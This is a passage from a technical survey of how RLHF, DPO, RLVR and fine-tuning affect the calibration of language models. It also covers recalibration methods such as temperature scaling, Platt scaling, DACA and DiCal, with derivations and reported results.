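RLHF, and RLVR in many versions, train a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, state the goal in a form equivalent to this one, where $\pi$ is the new model, $p_0$ the starting model and $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$:

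$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/p_0(y))$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to all answers and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. Define

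$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting $p_0 = Z\pi^* e^{-r/\beta}$ into the goal turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

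Suppose that, on each of a large group of questions, a calibrated model assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another. A reward model scores the first answer higher by 1, for reasons unrelated to truth. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the odds of the first answer from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^2 \approx 11.1$, or about 92% confidence. That answer is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 32 points. If the reward model instead scores the second answer higher by 1, the trained model assigns it 83%, though it is right only 40% of the time. With a heavier penalty of $\beta = 5$, confidence in the first answer would rise only to 65%.

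Raising a model's confidence is sometimes correct, because a reward can carry information about the truth. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 is exactly right if the feature that earns the extra reward is 7.4 times as likely to appear on the true answer as on the false one. This is Bayes' rule with the reward as the evidence. If the reward were always higher by 1 for the true answer, the trained model would be right every time but only 92% or 83% confident, so it would be underconfident. A model becomes overconfident when a reward shifts the odds by more than its information about the truth justifies.

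One special case connects this argument with temperature. Suppose the reward is higher for answers that the starting model already found probable, so that $r(y) = k \ln p_0(y)$. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1 + k/\beta},$$

which is what dividing the raw scores by a temperature of $\beta/(\beta + k)$ would produce. With $k = \beta$, the temperature is 0.5 and the 60/40 split becomes 69/31. For a one-letter answer, a fitted temperature could reverse this exactly. For longer answers the match is looser, because the formula changes the probabilities of whole answers and temperature acts on one token at a time.

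Clay and colleagues showed that training can concentrate a model's probabilities even when the reward contains no information. They trained a version of the open model OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. The entropy of its output, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, fell slightly, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%. They argue that the model samples its most probable answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers most. With 10,000 varied prompts, however, random rewards raised entropy. Clay and colleagues controlled the reward and the prompts, but they measured entropy rather than calibration, and developers do not use random rewards.

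### The penalty on hedging

Reward models respond to how confident an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions such as "What is the capital of X?", varying only the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements averaged a score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Plain statements also sound confident. In the paper's user study, people relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain".

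Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of this penalty in four sets of comparisons used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the annotators disliked hedging but didn't especially like certainty. The difference in hedging is small, and part of it may exist because hedged answers were worse in other ways. The test of the reward model is stronger evidence because it changed only the wording.

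Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models used for RLHF gave higher scores to responses that stated high numerical confidence, regardless of their quality.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised version used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. Base and post-trained Llama 2 models differed in the same way, although this comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised stage before it.

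A dislike of hedging most directly affects what a model writes. A model could learn to drop "I think" without changing the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, so this dislike does not explain the GPT-4 chart.

### Preference collapse

A different account starts from disagreement among people. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which the model favours the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected one $y_l$ by more than people do:

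$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)} > P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l).$$

The formula for the ideal model shows how this can happen even with perfect data. The usual reward model assumes that the odds of people preferring one answer to another are $e$ raised to the difference in reward. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the odds are 1.5 and the difference in reward is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405. Training then multiplies A's odds by $e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice for DPO, that factor is about 58. A model that initially gave the two answers equal probability now gives A 98%, although only 60% of people prefer it. DPO trains toward the same ideal model, so it has the same problem.

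Sparse labels make matters worse. If many people judge the same pair and 60% choose A, the DPO loss has a minimum, and training can settle there. Most pairs have only one verdict, however. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer since the start of training. The loss on such a pair is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. Huang and colleagues point out that this leaves the loss with no natural stopping point. The overconfident image classifiers had the same difficulty.

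Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO for ten passes over the same data. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so about 0.08 of the increase came from higher confidence and 0.05 from lower accuracy.

They then repeated the training with a cap on how much the loss could reward a growing margin. After five passes, ECE was 0.298 with the cap and 0.354 without it. After ten passes, it was 0.363 with the cap and 0.410 without it, but that gap equals the difference in accuracy, and average confidence, by the same calculation, was 84% in both runs. The cap slowed the rise in confidence but didn't prevent it, so unlimited margins can explain only part of the damage.

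Xiao and colleagues argue that training a model to favour one of two answers too strongly also makes it favour one letter too strongly on multiple-choice questions. They measured ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 for four models trained with RLHF or DPO. But they chose those models partly for their poor calibration, and they note that Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B was fairly well calibrated in their tests. They also did not vary how strongly the models favoured one answer to see whether calibration changed with it.

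A later study, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), directly varied the strength of training on preferences split 75/25 or 55/45 between two opposite kinds of answer. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, stronger reward pressure made the model lose steerability faster, meaning that prompting became less effective at shifting its answers towards another perspective. This supports the idea that preference training narrows a model's range of answers. The study measured collapse and steerability, so the link to miscalibrated probabilities on option letters is still an inference.

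### Supervised training and DPO compared

The accounts so far concern what a reward favours, but Nakkiran and colleagues point to a more general difference. Their explanation of why base models are calibrated depends on training with the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. Supervised fine-tuning keeps that rule, but RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not. The explanation therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after these three methods, though it does not imply that they must damage it.

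One study compared three versions of Mistral 7B on open questions: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first two were better calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. For this model, much of the damage therefore occurred in the DPO stage. The form of the loss was not necessarily responsible, because the DPO stage also introduced new training data.

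*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) removes most of that difference by comparing supervised fine-tuning with DPO on the same Qwen3 4B model, using the same questions and correct answers. DPO also needs a rejected answer for each correct one, which was a random wrong label on classification tasks and an empty string on GSM8K and TriviaQA. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. This is the best evidence that the training objective matters, although an empty string is a much cruder rejected answer than developers normally use.

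Supervised fine-tuning can also damage calibration. Huang and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released the model from each stage of training. Its answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, which makes the stages easier to compare. In the table, "confident" again means a geometric mean of at least 95%, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

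| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

If the geometric mean were a calibrated confidence, at most 5% of the confident answers would be wrong. Only the base model meets that standard. Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became 13.7 times as common, because the model gave roughly four times as many confident answers and the error rate among them roughly tripled. That error rate had already doubled after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

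A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still become miscalibrated if it memorizes its training examples, as the older image classifiers did. Fine-tuning sets are small, and developers often train on them more than once, which makes memorization more likely.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning examples can also damage calibration when they contain facts the model does not know. Suppose an example pairs the question "In which year did this minor poet die?" with the answer "1871". The person who wrote it knew the date or looked it up. Training raises the probability of a direct, unhedged answer even if the model does not know the date. The model may learn the date, but it may also learn to produce a date whenever someone asks for one.

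In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked which facts a model already knew, then fine-tuned it on sets of questions with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more wrong answers to questions about facts it had known before.

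Because the researchers controlled the share of unfamiliar facts, this is good evidence that such examples cause errors. But they measured accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss of calibration has the same cause. It also suggests why supervised fine-tuning might harm calibration in one model and not in another. The Qwen model in *Know When You're Wrong* was trained on questions from the same tasks it was tested on, whereas Tülu 3 was trained on a broad mixture of examples and then tested on questions about obscure people and places.

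### Right-or-wrong rewards

RLVR does not use human preferences, but its standard reward is not a proper scoring rule either. Take the 60/40 model again, on questions where its probabilities are calibrated. If it samples answers at those rates, its average reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.60. The model therefore earns more reward by becoming overconfident, and the reward lacks the log score's heavy penalty for confident errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that benchmarks create a similar incentive when they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

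The measured effect of RLVR on calibration is modest. In the Tülu 3 sequence, it raised the error rate among confident answers from about 12% to 13%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm. Average confidence rose during training, and a measure of calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362. The test was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, each sampled eight times. The model was already badly calibrated before training.

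GRPO introduces a separate bias through the way it compares answers. For each question, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied this step in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event whose outcome involved chance, such as the result of a biological experiment. Their reward was the log score, which should encourage honest probabilities. GRPO still produced overconfident predictions, while two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced calibrated ones.

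A short calculation shows why. Suppose the event happens with probability $p$, and the model's sampled predictions lie close to $q$ with a small standard deviation $s$. If the event happens, the log reward rises with the prediction at a rate of $1/q$. If it does not, the reward falls at a rate of $1/(1-q)$. The average push on the prediction is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero when $q = p$, so an honest forecast is stable.

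GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which is about $s/q$ if the event happens and $s/(1-q)$ if it does not. The division cancels the two rates and leaves a push of $1/s$ upwards or $1/s$ downwards. The average push becomes

$$\frac{p - (1-p)}{s} = \frac{2p-1}{s}.$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, whatever the model currently predicts. If an event has a 70% chance, the prediction keeps moving past 70% towards 100%. In effect, the division turns the log score into absolute error, an improper scoring rule that rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

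When Bereket and Leskovec removed only GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the overconfidence disappeared. Few other results on the causes of miscalibration isolate a single step so cleanly. The result applies to stated probabilities of chance events. In ordinary RLVR for mathematics, the right-or-wrong reward is not a proper scoring rule, so removing the division would not be enough to make reporting honest confidence the best policy.

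### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a second experiment on the chat format. For each MMLU question, they presented each of the four options in turn as a proposed answer. In one condition, the answer appeared in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. They then asked the post-trained model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

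Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the assistant's own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". ECE was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the differences in confidence were 8, 11 and 22 points.

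Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should have raised confidence in the user's answers, so it does not predict these results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own message as one it must have had reason to give. That inference would be partly sound if the model had chosen the answer itself, but it was unsound in this experiment because the researchers inserted all four options regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

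Models were still overconfident when the user proposed the answers. Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user proposed the answers, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the assistant's.

The question and the proposed answer stayed the same, so the experiment shows that presentation changes confidence. For written percentages, the follow-up question referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the effect. The effect cannot explain most of the calibration loss on option letters. In that test, the researchers read the model's probabilities before it gave an answer, and the whole chat template added only 2.7 points to ECE.

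### What survives post-training

Post-training can damage calibration while leaving discrimination intact. For example, if it acts like a lower temperature on two-option questions, the order of the confidences stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. The models were overconfident, but the probability of the chosen option still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The more accurate models showed better separation, measured by AUROC, but were not reliably better calibrated.

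Huang and colleagues are much more pessimistic about open questions. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones, which is close to chance. When they sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the model gave the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. However, they sampled at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least probable tokens, which both reduce disagreement between answers and may make semantic entropy look less useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues had found semantic entropy effective at detecting errors in several chat models.

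Token probabilities do better in Huang and colleagues' own data. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B was right on 89% of the answers it gave with at least 95% confidence and on 31% of the rest. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 74% and 22%. A user who relied on the 95% threshold would see far more errors than expected, especially with Qwen3 8B, but the confident answers were still much more likely to be right than the others.

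Training a model to reason may improve calibration, despite the incentives of right-or-wrong rewards. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the stated confidence of six reasoning models with that of similar models that do not reason at length, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

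The improvement seems to come from what the models write before they answer. When the researchers removed passages in which a model considered alternatives or went back over its work, calibration got worse. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. This is consistent with the evidence that RLVR raises confidence, since a model can become more confident during training and still benefit from checking an answer before it states its confidence.

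The effect of reasoning on sampling-based confidence depends on task difficulty. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

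## Does temperature scaling work on language models?

Post-training often inflates a model's confidence but preserves much of its ability to rank answers, so an obvious remedy is to correct the confidence afterwards. Post-hoc recalibration does this without changing the model's parameters, using questions with known answers to learn how to adjust the model's confidence to match its accuracy. Temperature scaling, the simplest version, works well on language models when the possible answers form a fixed list and the new questions resemble those used to fit the temperature. Its record is much weaker in other settings.

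### One fitted number

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores, or logits, by one positive number $T$ before applying the softmax. If $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$, its new probability is

$$P_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model's logits for "yes" and "no" are 4 and 1. The gap of 3 gives odds of $e^3 \approx 20$ to 1, or 95% confidence in "yes". At $T = 2$ the gap shrinks to 1.5, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, and confidence drops to 82%. At $T = 3$ confidence is 73%. If the model is right on 82% of the questions where it has this gap, $T = 2$ is the correct temperature for those questions.

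"Yes" remains the most likely answer at every temperature, because dividing two numbers by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. The method therefore does not change accuracy. A very high temperature makes all the answers almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero gives the most likely answer a probability of nearly 100%.

To choose $T$, a developer collects labelled questions that the model did not train on and finds the value with the best log score, which is an easy search. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that there is almost always a single best value, at which the model's average penalty equals the penalty that its own probabilities predict. The exception is when the model makes no mistakes on the labelled questions. The best temperature is then zero, which would make the model completely certain of everything, so using a very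 small set can make overconfidence worse.

Guo and colleagues used a single temperature to cut the overconfident 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. They also tried matrix scaling, which recomputes each class's score from all the others and needs 10,100 fitted numbers for 100 classes. It raised ECE to 0.255 because it overfitted the held-out images. The success of a single temperature suggested that the network was overconfident in much the same way across images.

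Temperature scaling descends from Platt scaling, a 1999 method for two-class problems. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and converts a score $z$ into the probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

Setting $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ gives temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro trace this one-parameter version to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

### Calibration temperature and generation temperature

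Most users of language models know temperature as a setting that makes text more or less varied by changing which tokens the model is likely to write. Calibration uses the same formula to change only the confidence attached to an answer. People usually set the generation temperature by hand but fit the calibration temperature to labelled data. A developer can generate an answer at a temperature of 0.7 and then compute its confidence at 2.5, even though generating text at 2.5 would produce many implausible words.

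Generation temperature affects measured confidence when that confidence comes from repeated samples. At a temperature near zero, every sample is the same and the model appears 100% confident. Mattei and Loureiro warn that raising the temperature at each token does not always make whole texts more varied, although it always increases the uncertainty of a single choice among fixed classes.

### From BERT to an RLHF model

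The first language models to be tested with temperature scaling were similar to the image classifiers. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, which developers typically fine-tuned to sort text into fixed categories. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four endings best continues a passage.

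Both models were already fairly well calibrated on test questions from the same source as their training data, with ECEs between 0.018 and 0.027. Temperature scaling lowered these to between 0.008 and 0.011. It helped much less on unfamiliar data. On HellaSWAG, a passage-completion test designed to be harder, BERT's ECE was 0.126 before scaling and 0.128 after.

Temperature scaling failed because the fitted temperature for the original passages was 0.99, which changes almost nothing, while HellaSWAG needed 3.61. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on the wrong answers, gave BERT an ECE of 0.057 on HellaSWAG without any scaling, but it raised the ECE on the original passages from 0.025 to 0.100.

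Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried temperature scaling on models they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked badly miscalibrated at first, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. On a two-option question, that temperature turns a confidence of 95% into 76%.

Anthropic's use of temperature scaling on its RLHF model is the clearest case of a frontier laboratory applying a method from classifier research unchanged. The result was stronger than the original in one respect, because Guo and colleagues fitted a new temperature for each dataset, while Anthropic used the same one throughout. We would expect this result if RLHF had acted roughly like a temperature of 0.4, which a temperature of 2.5 would reverse. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in tests of gender bias, where RLHF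 models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

But they described the test as a quick experiment and reported calibration curves without an ECE. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could fix.

### Why one temperature often fails

A single temperature can correct a model's confidence on every kind of question only if the model is equally overconfident on all of them. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence on two equally large groups of two-option questions, and is right on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. The model is calibrated on the first group at a temperature of 1 and on the second at about 7.3. A temperature fitted to both groups would be about 2.4, which lowers every confidence to 77.5%. That matches the model's overall accuracy, so ECE over the combined questions is zero, but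 the model is underconfident by 17.5 points on the first group and overconfident by 17.5 points on the second.

The best temperature for a model can differ widely between datasets. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, fitted temperatures to the confidence that eleven open models stated in their answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma 3 4B, the two values were 3.24 and 57.8.

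The distortion also varies from token to token. Most tokens in a chatbot's reply are grammar and connecting words, and only a few carry the facts, so a temperature fitted to whole replies mostly reflects the grammar and connecting words. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted a single temperature to a general collection of instructions and responses and applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat, an RLHF model. On MMLU, ECE fell only from 0.298 to 0.270. This test was harder than Anthropic's in one way, because it applied a temperature fitted to ordinary conversation to exam questions.

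Open-ended answers create a further problem because they have no fixed set of classes. Take again the model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Applying a temperature of 2 to these three strings lowers the combined probability of the two Paris wordings from 90% to 81%. If the model had put all 90% on one wording, the same temperature would have lowered it to 75%. So the corrected confidence depends on how many ways the model might phrase its answer, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

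Limited access to a model's outputs can also prevent temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that the method does not require logits, since raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result. Users of a commercial service can therefore apply it if the service reports the probability of every option. If the service returns only text, they have to use the model's stated confidence or repeated samples instead.

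### A temperature for each token or each task

One response is to vary the temperature from token to token. Xie and colleagues froze the language model and trained one additional layer that computes a temperature for each token from the model's internal state. The ranking of possible next tokens stays the same at every step, but the method can flatten the probabilities for a doubtful date much more than those for the words around it.

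They also changed the training loss. When the model's most probable token matched the reference text, the loss rewarded confidence in that token as usual. When it did not match, the loss rewarded spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The table shows the resulting ECEs for Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Test | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
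| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

These gains are large, especially since the extra layer was not trained on questions from the three tests. The gain was small for Qwen 7B Chat on TriviaQA, where ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. A good part of the improvement also came from the new loss. With two more conventional losses, the same layer's ECE on MMLU was higher, at 0.149 and 0.226. The single temperature was fitted with an ordinary log score, so the comparison does not show how well it would have done with the new loss.

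Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, instead chose a temperature for each task, aiming to handle new tasks that have no labelled answers. They trained a small network on many labelled tasks to predict a suitable temperature from the language model's internal representation of a question. For a new task, the network makes a prediction for each unlabelled question, and the average becomes the task's temperature. The method slows the language model by only about 0.5%, and a network trained on Llama 2 7B Chat also improved the calibration of the 70B version.

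Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per dataset worked better than one per question, which seems to conflict with the success of token-level temperatures. But the two studies also differ in their losses and training data, so comparing them does not show whether it is best to set the temperature per dataset, per question or per token.

### Using the base model in place of labels

If pretraining produces good calibration and post-training damages it, the base model's probabilities might replace the labels that temperature scaling normally requires. One could give both models the same unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

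*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* explains why fitting a post-trained model's temperature to match its base model's probabilities goes wrong when the two models have different top answers. Suppose the base model gives option A 70% and each of the other three options 10%, while the post-trained model gives B the highest probability. No temperature can make A the post-trained model's top answer. The closest it can get to the base model is to give A and B equal probability, which requires an infinite temperature. Questions like this one push the fitted temperature too high and leave the model underconfident.

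The paper's method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, it lowered average ECE on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for temperature scaling with labels. The labelled version fit a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, and may have done slightly worse because it had too few labels per subject. DACA can also use a different model's base version as the reference. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B, it cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

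Discarding the questions on which the models disagree is a problem because the resulting temperature is still applied to them. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside the models by reading off a provisional answer at each layer. When the base and post-trained models agreed on the final answer, their provisional answers stayed similar throughout, and the post-trained model was simply more confident. When the models disagreed, their provisional answers typically diverged abruptly at one intermediate layer.

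Their method, first called Dual-Align and later DiCal, still produces one temperature. For questions without a sharp split, it matches the two models' final probabilities. The sharper the split, the more weight it gives to a second target, which is for support for the chosen answer to be spread over the remaining layers about as evenly as in the base model. The table gives ECEs on MMLU.

| Post-trained model | No scaling | DACA | DiCal | Temperature with labels |
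|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

For these models, DiCal works almost as well as fitting the temperature on labelled data. It helped much less on Qwen2.5 32B, where it lowered ECE from 0.113 to 0.092. The labelled column also shows that a single temperature can still calibrate recent post-trained models very well if the answers are option letters and the labels come from the same test.

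Open-ended questions are harder for these methods. *SupportCal* (2026), which also uses disagreements but weights them by how far other pretrained models support the answer, covers only tasks with fixed labels. Thermometer, DACA and DiCal handle open-ended answers by turning them into a fixed list of options, usually by asking the model whether its proposed answer is true. One of the two methods in *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the temperature. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This keeps the base model's calibration as the reference but requires running a second model on every answer.

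Developers may also need new labels each time they update a model, because a fitted temperature can go out of date. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) fitted a temperature to a model and then trained that model further in several rounds. When an 8B model was trained only on reference data, the old temperature gave a final ECE of 0.247, while a newly fitted one gave 0.059. A temperature chosen without labels, by matching the entropy of the model's probabilities, gave 0.057. When the models were trained on their own output in the standard way, the old temperature remained almost as good as a new one. The need to refit therefore depends on the kind of training, so it is safer to check after each update.

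### Temperature scaling and its rivals

Researchers have compared temperature scaling with three older methods. Platt scaling also fits a second number, $b$. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the position and height of the steps.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked models to rate texts for qualities such as politeness and to state the probability that each rating was close to the human one. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) made a similar comparison using stated confidence on question sets. The table combines some ECEs from both papers with results from Shen's study of small models.

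| Model and task | Source | No correction | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, funniness of headlines | Wang and colleagues | 0.329 | 0.136 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC-Challenge | Shen | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ARC-Challenge | Shen | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | *Wired for Overconfidence* | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |
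| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | *Wired for Overconfidence* | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |

Temperature scaling matches Platt scaling in two rows and fails badly in the other three. Shen proved why this can happen. A stated confidence concerns only two outcomes, right and wrong, so temperature scaling divides its log-odds by $T$. Any confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division, so the corrected confidence stays above 50%. If a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, its ECE after scaling must be greater than 0.5 minus its accuracy. Gemma 3 1B was right on 25.5% of the ARC questions, so no temperature could bring its ECE below 0.245. Platt scaling has no such floor because $b$ can lower all the confidences.

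Eight of Shen's 22 model-task combinations hit this limit. In five of the other 14, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than Platt scaling. Temperature scaling therefore works worst when a model is wrong more often than right and the confidence concerns a single yes-or-no claim. With four option letters the floor is 25%, and a model's accuracy rarely falls below that.

Work on code supports the same conclusion. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses temperature scaling for images but Platt scaling for language tasks, on the grounds that a program can only pass or fail its tests. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective. It also found that replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

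A low ECE after Platt scaling can be misleading. Wang and colleagues observed that the method often moved nearly all confidences close to the model's overall accuracy, which makes them correct on average but uninformative about individual answers. They preferred temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of answers, but their Brier scores give little support for that preference.

For GPT-5-mini on the headlines, the Brier score was 0.337 before correction, 0.251 after temperature scaling and 0.235 after Platt scaling. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so temperature scaling had probably moved most confidences to about 50%. With an ECE of 0.136, that implies an accuracy of about 36%. A constant forecast of 36% would score about 0.23, so Platt scaling did no better than using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Both methods had made the confidences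 nearly uniform, but Platt scaling had set them closer to the model's accuracy.

Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling keeps the ranking whenever $a$ is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's cases. Isotonic regression can lose some of the ranking because each flat step creates ties. In Shen's data, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

A single temperature preserves the confidence ranking of two-option questions, but it can change the ranking slightly when some questions have more options. At $T = 2$, a top answer at 65% with three equally likely alternatives falls to 44%, while a top answer at 60% with one alternative falls only to 55%, which reverses their order. A temperature that varies by token or task can reorder answers much more, so it could improve discrimination.

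A fixed correction to stated confidence can't make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, and Shen's corrections reduced its ECE from 0.068 to about 0.05. But Platt scaling could not change its AUROC of 0.509, so the corrected confidence still gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

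## Did ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout carry over?

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce several predictions for the same question and measure how far they agree. This gives new evidence about whether an answer is right, whereas recalibration only adjusts the answer's confidence score. Neither ensembles nor dropout became standard for language models, but researchers kept the idea of measuring disagreement, along with an entropy formula, and applied both to repeated answers from a single model. This takes far less compute, but it can miss errors that separately trained models would expose.

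### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. A developer trains $M$ copies of the same network on the full training set, using a proper scoring rule such as the log score. Each copy starts from different random parameters and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities:

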